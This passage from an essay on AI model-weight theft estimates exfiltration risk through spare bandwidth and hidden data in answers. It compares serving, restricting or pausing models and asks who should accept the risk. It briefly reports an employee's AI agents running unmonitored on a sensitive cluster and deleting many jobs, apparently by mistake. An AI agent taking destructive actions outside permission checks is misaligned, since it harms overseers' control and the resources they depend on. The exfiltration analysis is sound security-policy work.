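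$$0.7^{8.6} \approx 0.046$$

If the company thinks there is a 2 percent chance each year of a break-in like this, the annual risk of a completed theft is 0.02 × 0.046 = 0.0009, or about 1 in 1,100. The statement could read:

> We accept a risk of about 1 in 1,100 a year that criminals who control our inference servers will copy the complete weights through spare network capacity. We also accept that they could hide up to 28 megabytes a day in answers. These figures do not cover states, physical theft or staff with direct access to the weights. The chief executive and the head of security have signed this statement. It expires in six months, or earlier if traffic grows by a quarter.

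The figure of 1 in 1,100 depends heavily on the detection rate. If the daily chance of detection is only 5 percent, the thief succeeds 64 percent of the time and the annual risk rises to 1 in 78. The company could test its guess by having trusted staff send random data out through the spare capacity, without telling the people who watch the alarms, and counting the days until somebody notices.

The 25-year estimate also assumes that traffic stays constant, so the statement needs an expiry date. If traffic grew by 40 percent a quarter, as Google's did recently, and the thief kept taking the same share of the answers, a full copy would take about 2.6 years.

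The excluded risks could easily be larger than the calculated one. If states alone had a 2 percent chance each year of stealing the weights, that risk would be more than twenty times the statement's figure of 1 in 1,100. A reader who saw only that figure would badly underestimate the risk.

### Serve, restrict or stop

Once a company has an honest estimate, it still has to decide what to serve. People in the field defend four quite different answers.

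Most developers accept the risk and serve their models widely. The revenue pays for research and security, and customers get something useful. Public access also brings scrutiny that a private model doesn't get. Anthropic expects that the equivalent of dozens of researchers are looking for serious problems in its deployed models at any time, and customers also report strange behaviour. It also worries that if only the careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

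Anthropic concluded in August that its continued development passes a cost-benefit test. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, sees some merit in the argument but says the company obviously can't be objective about it. Every developer can also make the same point about its competitors' pace. Even if the argument justifies serving models, it doesn't justify any particular level of security, since a company can serve its models and still spend more on protecting them.

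A more cautious company could serve only weaker models to the public, so that a thief who broke into the public cluster would get less. This works only if the public model has different weights. Anthropic limited access to Mythos 5 because of its skill at cyberattacks, and released Fable 5 to the public with stricter filters. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* states that the two have identical weights, so someone who stole Fable 5 would also have Mythos 5 and could run it without the filters. Such restrictions help against misuse by customers, but they don't make a theft less serious.

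The company can also keep its strongest model for internal use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has no plans to release a model called Model 2. Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions it never meant to release, so this wasn't necessarily a security decision. Keeping a model internal removes the channel through answers sent to customers, but the model still has internal users. Mowshowitz thinks the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad, and objects that Anthropic still treats attacks by states as out of scope.

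Internal clusters can be poorly monitored too. At Anthropic, an employee's AI agents once ran without monitoring or permission checks on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Staff found out only because one of the agents deleted many jobs, apparently by mistake.

The last option is to stop until security improves. According to GovAI, Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pausing development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. The current version has no such general rule, but it commits Anthropic to delaying a highly capable model if the company has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

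OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August 2026 while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It also tightened sandboxing, network access and permissions across its research systems.

Pausing training is a sensible way to protect the next model, because nobody can steal weights that don't exist yet, but it doesn't protect the weights already on inference servers. A company could remove the risk of their theft only by taking the model out of service and deleting or locking away the copies, which costs far more than delaying a training run.

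A company can combine these options. It might serve a model widely once equivalents are freely available, keep a more dangerous one on a small internal cluster, and delay training the next one until it can protect that cluster from states. This seems easier to justify than applying one standard to every model, though the company gives up revenue from its best model while competitors may be selling theirs.

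### Who may accept the risk

The people who accept the exfiltration risk are not the people who would suffer most if they were wrong. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve that decision only if it relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models are risky too. At OpenAI, the leadership can approve or reject the advice of an internal safety group, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Google leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without saying who that is.

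If a stolen model helped someone release a pathogen, many of the victims would never have used the model, earned anything from it or been asked about the risk. The company would lose money and perhaps its reputation. A company that weighs only its own losses will therefore spend less on security than the risk to everyone else warrants.

The public benefits of AI may justify taking some risk, but they aren't a reason for the developer alone to decide how much. A developer might point out that no industry gets permission from each person it endangers, and that people who live near dams and chemical plants share in the benefits, as the public does with AI. But the owner of a dam usually has to meet limits set by a public authority and let inspectors in. An AI developer largely chooses its own limit, decides which attackers count, and measures its own performance.

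Anthropic broadly agrees, saying the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. For now, it gives full versions of its risk reports to at least 200 employees, who can object. It requires an outside review only if a report both covers models that cross its threshold for automating AI research and leaves important information out of the public version. But the trust can ask for a review at any time.

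Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge the risk a company accepts. Companies have a legitimate reason to withhold details such as Anthropic's caveats about its protections, because describing a weakness also helps thieves. But a company could publish a rough minimum time for a theft, the kinds of attackers it doesn't expect to stop, and the date of its next review without revealing where to break in. Legislators and the public could then at least see how much risk the company has accepted on their behalf.
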